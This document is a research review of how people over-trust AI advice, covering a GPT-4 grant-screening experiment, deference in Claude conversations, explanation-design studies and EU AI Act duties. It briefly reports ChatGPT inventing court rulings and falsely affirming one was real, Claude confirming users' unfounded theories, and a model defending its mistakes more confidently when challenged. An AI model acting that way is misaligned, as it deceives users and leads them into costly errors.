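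The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Only 72 of the evaluators had ties to Solve, as staff, reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates, though news reports call all 228 experienced. Each person worked under two of the three conditions. The recommendation without reasons still showed whether the application had passed or failed each criterion, which hinted at the grounds. The other version also gave about 200 words of reasons per criterion. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without advice included some help from AI.

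### How often evaluators followed the AI

Evaluators who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw a bare recommendation and 75% among those who also saw reasons. This two-point gap would be about three points if both groups had seen the same mix of applications. The group with bare recommendations happened to see more applications that GPT-4 had passed, and evaluators readily agreed with GPT-4 on those.

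The average also hides where the reasons had an effect. These are the shares of decisions that matched GPT-4's verdict:

| GPT-4's verdict | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds, where they raised agreement by 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). This fits the cost-benefit account, because evaluators can check an application for a prototype but can't look up whether a project is good enough. However, subjective rejections also left the most room for reasons to raise agreement, because evaluators already followed the other kinds of recommendation more than 80% of the time when no reasons were given.

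GPT-4 rejected only 17 applications on subjective grounds, so the 12-point effect depends on what it wrote about those 17. Evaluators saw the same applications under all three conditions, so differences between applications are unlikely to have caused the effect. However, a different set of applications might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

Evaluators with ties to Solve followed the reasons for subjective rejections about as much as the others did. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier conference paper by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues on the same experiment, also reports an influence at every level of expertise. This seems to conflict with the results for radiologists, who were not noticeably more likely to accept wrong diagnoses when the reasoning was longer. But Lane and colleagues defined an expert as someone affiliated with Solve, who may know little about, say, vaccine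 storage.

Limited time may be part of the explanation. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. At 240 words a minute, reading the reasons for one criterion takes 50 seconds, and reading them for all five takes more than four minutes. Evaluators who saw reasons took no longer to decide than the others, so any time they spent reading the reasons left less time for the application.

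Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. In their regression, evaluators who saw GPT-4's reasons for an objective rejection overruled it less often if they clicked more. Each unit of clicking (on a logarithmic scale) lowered their estimated chance of passing such an application by 11 percentage points, compared with 39 points for evaluators without AI advice. Lane and colleagues nevertheless report that evaluators who saw reasons were more likely to overrule these rejections if they clicked more, and they take this as an early sign of a skill in questioning AI.

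### Changing conclusions about quality

The rates of agreement have stayed similar across successive versions of the research, but the conclusions about quality have changed. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 version, presents the recommendations with reasons as particularly effective because people followed them more, but greater agreement is a benefit only if the recommendations are right.

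A later copy of the working paper, from 2025, compares the evaluators' decisions with ratings by Solve's judges, each of whom rated six of the applications. If evaluators are choosing well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table shows this difference in rating points:

| What the judges rated | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
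|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

AI advice helped evaluators separate strong applications from weak ones, whether or not it came with reasons. The paper states that recommendations without reasons led to better choices than recommendations with them, but the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance.

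The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), is closer to these figures. It concludes that AI advice improved screening compared with no advice, with or without reasons, and that adding reasons increased compliance but did not further improve quality. It also reports signs that reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential.

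The 2026 revision is less favourable to explanations, finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Explanations substantially increased false negatives, which are applications that evaluators rejected but a panel of experts would have let through. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology firm Okoone, adds that the panel had four members and that explanations also reduced false positives, the weak applications that evaluators let through.

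One likely cause of the shift is a change in the standard for a correct decision, from the judges' average ratings to a panel's verdict on whether each application should pass. For example, a project with middling ratings might still deserve a second look, and rejecting it would count as an error only by the panel's standard.

The revision also reports that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly overrules a wrong recommendation. Evaluators overruled 40% of GPT-4's rejections when they saw no reasons and 35% when they saw reasons. Those figures include mistaken overrides, so the drop doesn't measure how many correct ones were lost. The rise in false negatives is better evidence that some of the lost overrides would have been correct.

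Part of that rise would have happened even if reasons had not impaired evaluators' judgement, because people who reject more applications usually reject more good ones too. Evaluators passed 68% of applications without advice, 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with reasons. Reasons may therefore have affected evaluators' strictness more than their ability to tell good projects from bad.

### Persuasive and consistent reasons

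Lane and colleagues (2025) also examined which written reasons people followed. People agreed more with the recommendation when the reasons were more persuasive and when the reasons given for different criteria were consistent. The researchers suggest that evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right.

This adds evidence that people respond to the quality of an explanation, not just its presence. Comparing decisions given with and without reasons cannot show this difference.

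This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from one model reading the same application five times, not from five people examining it independently. If the model misunderstood what the project was for, the same misunderstanding could appear under several criteria and make the case for rejection look stronger.

The analysis is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign how persuasive or consistent the reasons were. Obvious faults in a project make it easier for a model to argue persuasively and consistently against it, but people would tend to reject such a project anyway. In the online experiment that randomly assigned neutral and extremely persuasive explanations, the persuasive ones did not make people follow the AI more.

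### Why "wrong" is harder to define here

Unlike a melanoma diagnosis, the judgment that a health project deserves a second look can't be checked with a laboratory test. Experts can disagree, and later events may not settle the matter, since a rejected project doesn't get the money and support that might have made it succeed.

GPT-4's verdicts also depended on a cut-off that Lane and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary. They chose 75% because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. A project that GPT-4 gave a 70% chance of meeting the quality criterion therefore failed, but it would have passed on that criterion with a cut-off of 65%. A rejection can be right for an organisation with too few reviewers even if an expert thinks the project is promising and should have passed. In interviews, screeners said they often gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, which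 helps to explain why people without advice passed 68% of applications when GPT-4 passed 42%.

Experts may be biased too. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of research on AI and new products, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI trained on a panel's past decisions can reproduce the panel's biases on a larger scale. GPT-4 saw only a few of Solve's past decisions as examples, but the same concern applies. If those decisions and the expert benchmark shared a preference for familiar kinds of project, GPT-4 would look more accurate than it was.

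Letting a weak application through wastes some of a judge's time, while rejecting a strong one ends its chances in that competition. If Solve cares more about missing good projects, the reasons did more harm than the total number of errors suggests.

### What conversation records show

Records of everyday use cover far more people than any experiment, but they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Chatbots nearly always give reasons with their answers, so there is no group of users who received the same answers without reasons to compare against. Users also choose what to ask and when to check. A person who accepts an answer may be responding to the argument, the chatbot's reputation or a deadline, or may already have known the answer was right.

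The largest study of deference in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI classifier to look for situations in which a chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for "authority projection", in which a user treats the chatbot as an authority over their decisions.

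Severe authority projection appeared in about one conversation in 3,900, which would amount to about 26,000 a day if people had 100 million such conversations daily. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's unfounded theory, appeared in about one in 1,300, and milder forms were much more common.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because the records rarely show what people did afterwards. These figures don't estimate how often people over-trust AI. The classifier would probably miss someone who asks for a drug dose, accepts a convincing but wrong answer and closes the window without saying anything deferential. But it would count a user who calls the chatbot "master" and follows advice that happens to be good.

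In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general, which is relevant to sycophancy. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values or judgement, and some of these users expressed regret. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

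### How often people check

In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes at work. The survey shows that skipping checks is common, but it doesn't show what share of answers people leave unchecked. Not every answer needs checking, and people can report only the mistakes they noticed.

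In another 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 office workers and other professionals for examples of how they used generative AI. Those who were more confident in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking about it, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This is only a correlation, and some of the people who trusted the AI may have had good reason to.

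Reading an answer carefully may not be enough to judge it. MedINT's *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly, and AI May Make It Even Harder* (2026) describes a study in which physicians' satisfaction with an AI's answers to difficult questions from medical practice was not related to the answers' accuracy. Some answers sounded authoritative but cited research on other questions. MedINT took part in the study and sells a competing service, so it has an interest in the result.

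Asking the chatbot to defend its answer can make over-trust worse. Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* describes Harvard Business School research on how a model responded when users challenged it. Its replies appeared more certain and better sourced, added further steps and variables to the argument, or acknowledged the user's concern before returning to the same conclusion. Users may mistake the longer argument for a second check, although it comes from the same model.

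### Invented cases in court

A New York lawyer made this mistake in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find earlier rulings that supported his client. It supplied several that did not exist, with names, dates and quotations, and his firm cited them in court. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

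When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the judge ordered copies, and Schwartz's firm submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He noted that one of the invented rulings looked in some ways like a real one, but he called its legal analysis "gibberish".

The ruling contained little sound logic, so logic can hardly have persuaded the lawyers; its form and apparent source seem to have convinced them. Schwartz told the court that he had not believed ChatGPT could invent cases, which suggests he trusted the system too much. But he was speaking to a judge who might punish him, and a lawyer who hadn't bothered to check might have said the same.

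The same problem later occurred outside the courts. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained references to non-existent research and an invented quotation from a court ruling. Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. The department that commissioned the report said the report's recommendations had not changed, so the false references may have harmed its credibility more than its conclusions.

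Such cases show that professionals act on convincing false output and that some have faced consequences for it, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases involving invented AI material by November 2025, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI by then, or how many errors they caught before filing. The list also over-represents mistakes that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented ruling with a quick search, but may not realise that an AI wrote a bad argument from a real ruling and that the lawyer who filed it never questioned it.

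## Experiments on explanation designs that reduce over-trust

Many AI mistakes are harder to find than an invented court ruling, so several research teams have tried to design explanations that make such mistakes easier to spot. Other teams have changed when people see the AI's advice, or whether they see it at all.

A design can lower over-reliance by making people distrust all of the AI's advice, so a useful design should also raise discrimination, the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

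### Making an answer easy to check

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had the clearest success. The researchers tested their cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 people. In the main task, participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

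The paper gives its estimates without a unit, but they appear to be differences in log-odds. On that reading, they convert into these odds ratios for accepting a wrong suggestion:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation against highlighted route, easy mazes | 1.2 | 0.2–8.8 |
| The same, medium mazes | 2.5 | 0.7–8.0 |
| The same, hard mazes | 5.7 | 2.4–16 |
| The same, hard mazes, in a later study with bonuses | 12 | 5.6–29 |
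| Written against highlighted route, medium mazes | 5.1 | 1.7–16 |
| Written against highlighted route, hard mazes | 5.1 | 2.0–13 |
| Bonus of 1 cent per maze against 50 cents, hard mazes | 2.5 | 1.5–4.3 |

If half of the people without an explanation accepted a wrong suggestion, a ratio of 5.7 would mean about 15% of those with a highlighted route did.

Highlighting clearly helped only in the hard, 50-by-50-square mazes. In the easy ones, people could find the exit themselves without much trouble. Written routes contained the same information but did no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty, because the user had to trace every move on the maze.

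The researchers didn't report how often people accepted right suggestions, but highlighting the routes also raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes. Because the AI was right four times out of five, any drop in people's accuracy when it was right must have been less than a quarter of their gain when it was wrong. The highlighting therefore did more than make people suspicious of the AI's suggestions in general.

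In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. Real systems can rarely flag their errors this way, because an AI that could mark the exact point where its reasoning failed could also correct or withhold the answer.

A highlighted route is easy to check because everything a user needs to test it is on the screen. An unbroken route proves that the exit is right. A fluent paragraph may depend on facts that it doesn't establish, such as the size of the board in the rice problem, so it can support a wrong answer without any visible fault.

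Vasconcelos and colleagues had difficulty getting the same result with text. Before the maze studies, they had people answer questions about Wikipedia passages in which the AI highlighted its answer. They stopped early because the effects did not appear large, and concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques for making explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

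People seem to notice when an explanation saves them work. In the last study, participants could give up part of their payment for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for a written one, although 100 credits were worth only ten cents. The effect of the larger bonus also suggests that people sometimes over-rely on AI because they choose not to check it, and that they can change this choice when a mistake costs them more money.

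### Sources and visible contradictions

Chatbots can link to sources in their answers. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such links with 308 people, using the arguments they had collected from ChatGPT for right and wrong answers. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI called Theta gave the right answer to four of them. Its answers appeared with or without reasons, and with or without links to three sources.

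| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. Reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding reasons to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up by almost 9 points.

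Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source, and overall, people clicked on at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still gave its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

Kim and colleagues also found that the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, which users cannot always expect. ChatGPT, for example, invented the rulings in *Mata v. Avianca*. But when the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, people with sources were more confident in their final answers than people without them (5.43 against 4.92 out of 7), although most of those with sources had accepted the mistake.

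People also accepted wrong answers less often when the argument contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when the argument was consistent). One argument claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. These contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. None of the arguments for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

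Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users. This may be feasible, since the AI models that Park and colleagues tested found most of the contradictions planted in an explanation. But most of the arguments for wrong answers had no contradictions, and users might take a missing warning to mean that those answers were safe to trust.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer because people rarely follow links. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. It was right about four of them. Participants could open two evidence documents with a click. They then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more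 research.

One group saw no reasons, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

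The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the reasons had no measurable effect. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people assess the AI's output critically. That is plausible, because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. However, every group had this access, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

People may also have rejected wrong verdicts more often than in other experiments because they could ask for more research even when they had no better answer. Some of the evidence also made the task easier. One document about the windmill claim included the words "No, a professor didn't say", which nearly gives the answer.

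People checked less when they saw reasons. Among those who saw no reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the certainty. Checking less did not noticeably increase mistakes here, but it could if an explanation misrepresented its evidence. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, although these correlations were small.

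### Evidence for and against each option

In all of these designs, the AI still gives an answer. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option and the person decides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". A loan officer using evaluative AI would see the evidence that an applicant will repay and the evidence that they won't, but no recommendation.

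Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether the prices of twelve houses were low, medium or high. For each feature *x* of a house and each possible price *h*, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(*x* | *h*) ÷ P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The upper probability is the share of houses in that price range that have the feature, and the lower one is the share among all other houses. If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses had a fireplace, a fireplace would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against that price. The system treats the features as independent, so their weights can be added.

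The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. Only one group saw the prediction, so the table shows how often people's answers matched it:

| What participants saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence on it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
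| Evidence on all three prices, without the prediction | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Compared with the usual design, showing evidence on all three prices lowered agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and with right ones by about 7. People took no longer to decide. In a smaller follow-up study, some participants said they could see when two prices had similar support, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

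The evidence itself could still mislead people. One house in the follow-up had a high price, but the evidence clearly pointed to a medium one, and everyone who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. The 375 participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored these estimates with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

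| Help from the AI | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The last row, the test of evaluative AI, had the worst average score, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The scores also don't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, compared with 1.6 for those who could click buttons to see evidence. Even without a recommendation, people evidently left some of the thinking to the AI.

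The two experiments may disagree partly because their AIs differed in accuracy. Le and colleagues' AI was wrong half of the time, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Suppose that people behaved the same way with a better AI, and that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price. Replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option would gain 20.6 points when the AI was wrong and lose 6.6 when it was right, so the gains and losses would balance if the AI were right about 76% of the time. The real break-even point is probably lower, because some people who avoid one wrong price choose another. Kornowicz's AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, so there may have been little or nothing to gain.

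### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an AI's advice without thinking, but leaves the explanation unchanged. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds. People had to request the AI's advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also made people accept correct advice less often. Kornowicz notes that overall performance was no better than with ordinary explanations. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that depends on user ratings has little reason to adopt them.

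In a later experiment, Gajos and Mamykina hid the AI's recommendation but still showed its explanation, hoping that people would study the explanation more carefully. Participants made better decisions and learned more about the task. But according to Le and colleagues, the AI in that experiment was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether people caught mistakes. Le and colleagues tested a similar design with an AI that was wrong half of the time. Hiding the prediction lowered agreement with wrong predictions by 20 points and with right ones by 23. Participants often ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

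Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, described by Le and colleagues, people who answered first were more likely to revise their answers, but were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the advice immediately. The order also made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments.

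In Kornowicz's experiment, people who had to press buttons to see the evidence did no better than people who always saw it. Only 63% of those who had to press buttons opened all the evidence every time.

The cost-benefit account may explain why forcing often affects right and wrong advice alike. A delay makes relying on the AI slower, but it gives no information about whether a particular answer is wrong. Someone who can't judge the answer will be no better at it after 30 seconds. For a person who makes 100 decisions a day, that delay would also add 50 minutes of waiting.

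A more selective approach is to show the AI's recommendation only when it is likely to be right. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance. Like selective explanation in medicine, this approach needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is right.

### Local explanations and the people who read them

The same explanation may also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI's prediction and confidence score. Some participants saw a local explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant affected the prediction. Others saw a model-centric explanation, which used rules or a summary of how the model behaves.

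When the AI was right, local explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, with an odds ratio of 1.46. The regression implies that acceptance rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence, so the confidence score affected acceptance more than the type of explanation did.

Cau and Spano report that when the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of the explanation type depended on people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, over-reliance was about 28% with model-centric explanations and 11% with local ones. Among those with a high need for cognition, it was 17% with model-centric explanations and 24% with local ones. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may engage more deeply with a local explanation and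 convince themselves that the AI's wrong answer is right.

This evidence is weak. It comes from only 133 decisions, and the interaction was barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the paper's regression, which implies over-reliance of 62% to 81% in the hiring task, although the effects go in the same directions. The analysis leaves out the AI's high-confidence mistakes, which people may find harder to resist. Everyone in it saw an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

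The loan experiment also did not cleanly compare local and general explanations, because its "model-centric" explanations came from Anchors, a method that finds a rule to account for one particular prediction.

Other experiments do not show a consistent pattern for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected it to change the effect of highlighted routes in hard mazes, but found no clear sign that it did. Cau and Spano cite the work on cognitive forcing as evidence that people who enjoy thinking may benefit more from being made to think, but more recent studies suggest that forcing may not be enough even for them. It is too early to choose explanations for people based on a personality questionnaire.

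### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be explainable and identifies automation bias as a risk. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess whether people can repay loans or form part of certain medical devices. A general chatbot that someone asks about headaches would not usually count as high-risk.

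Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't require providers to test whether an explanation helps people reject wrong output, so a provider could choose a format that people find clear and convincing but that makes them accept more mistakes.

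Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, however, a warning that the AI could be wrong made people check more.

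The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Like cognitive forcing, this delays action on the AI's output, but it also adds a second judgement, which is most useful if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, the right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role in it and the main elements of the decision. Rejected applicants know their own circumstances and have a strong reason to look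 for mistakes, so they may be less likely than the loan officer to over-trust the explanation. But they can't challenge the real reason for the refusal unless the explanation is faithful.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to these systems yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.
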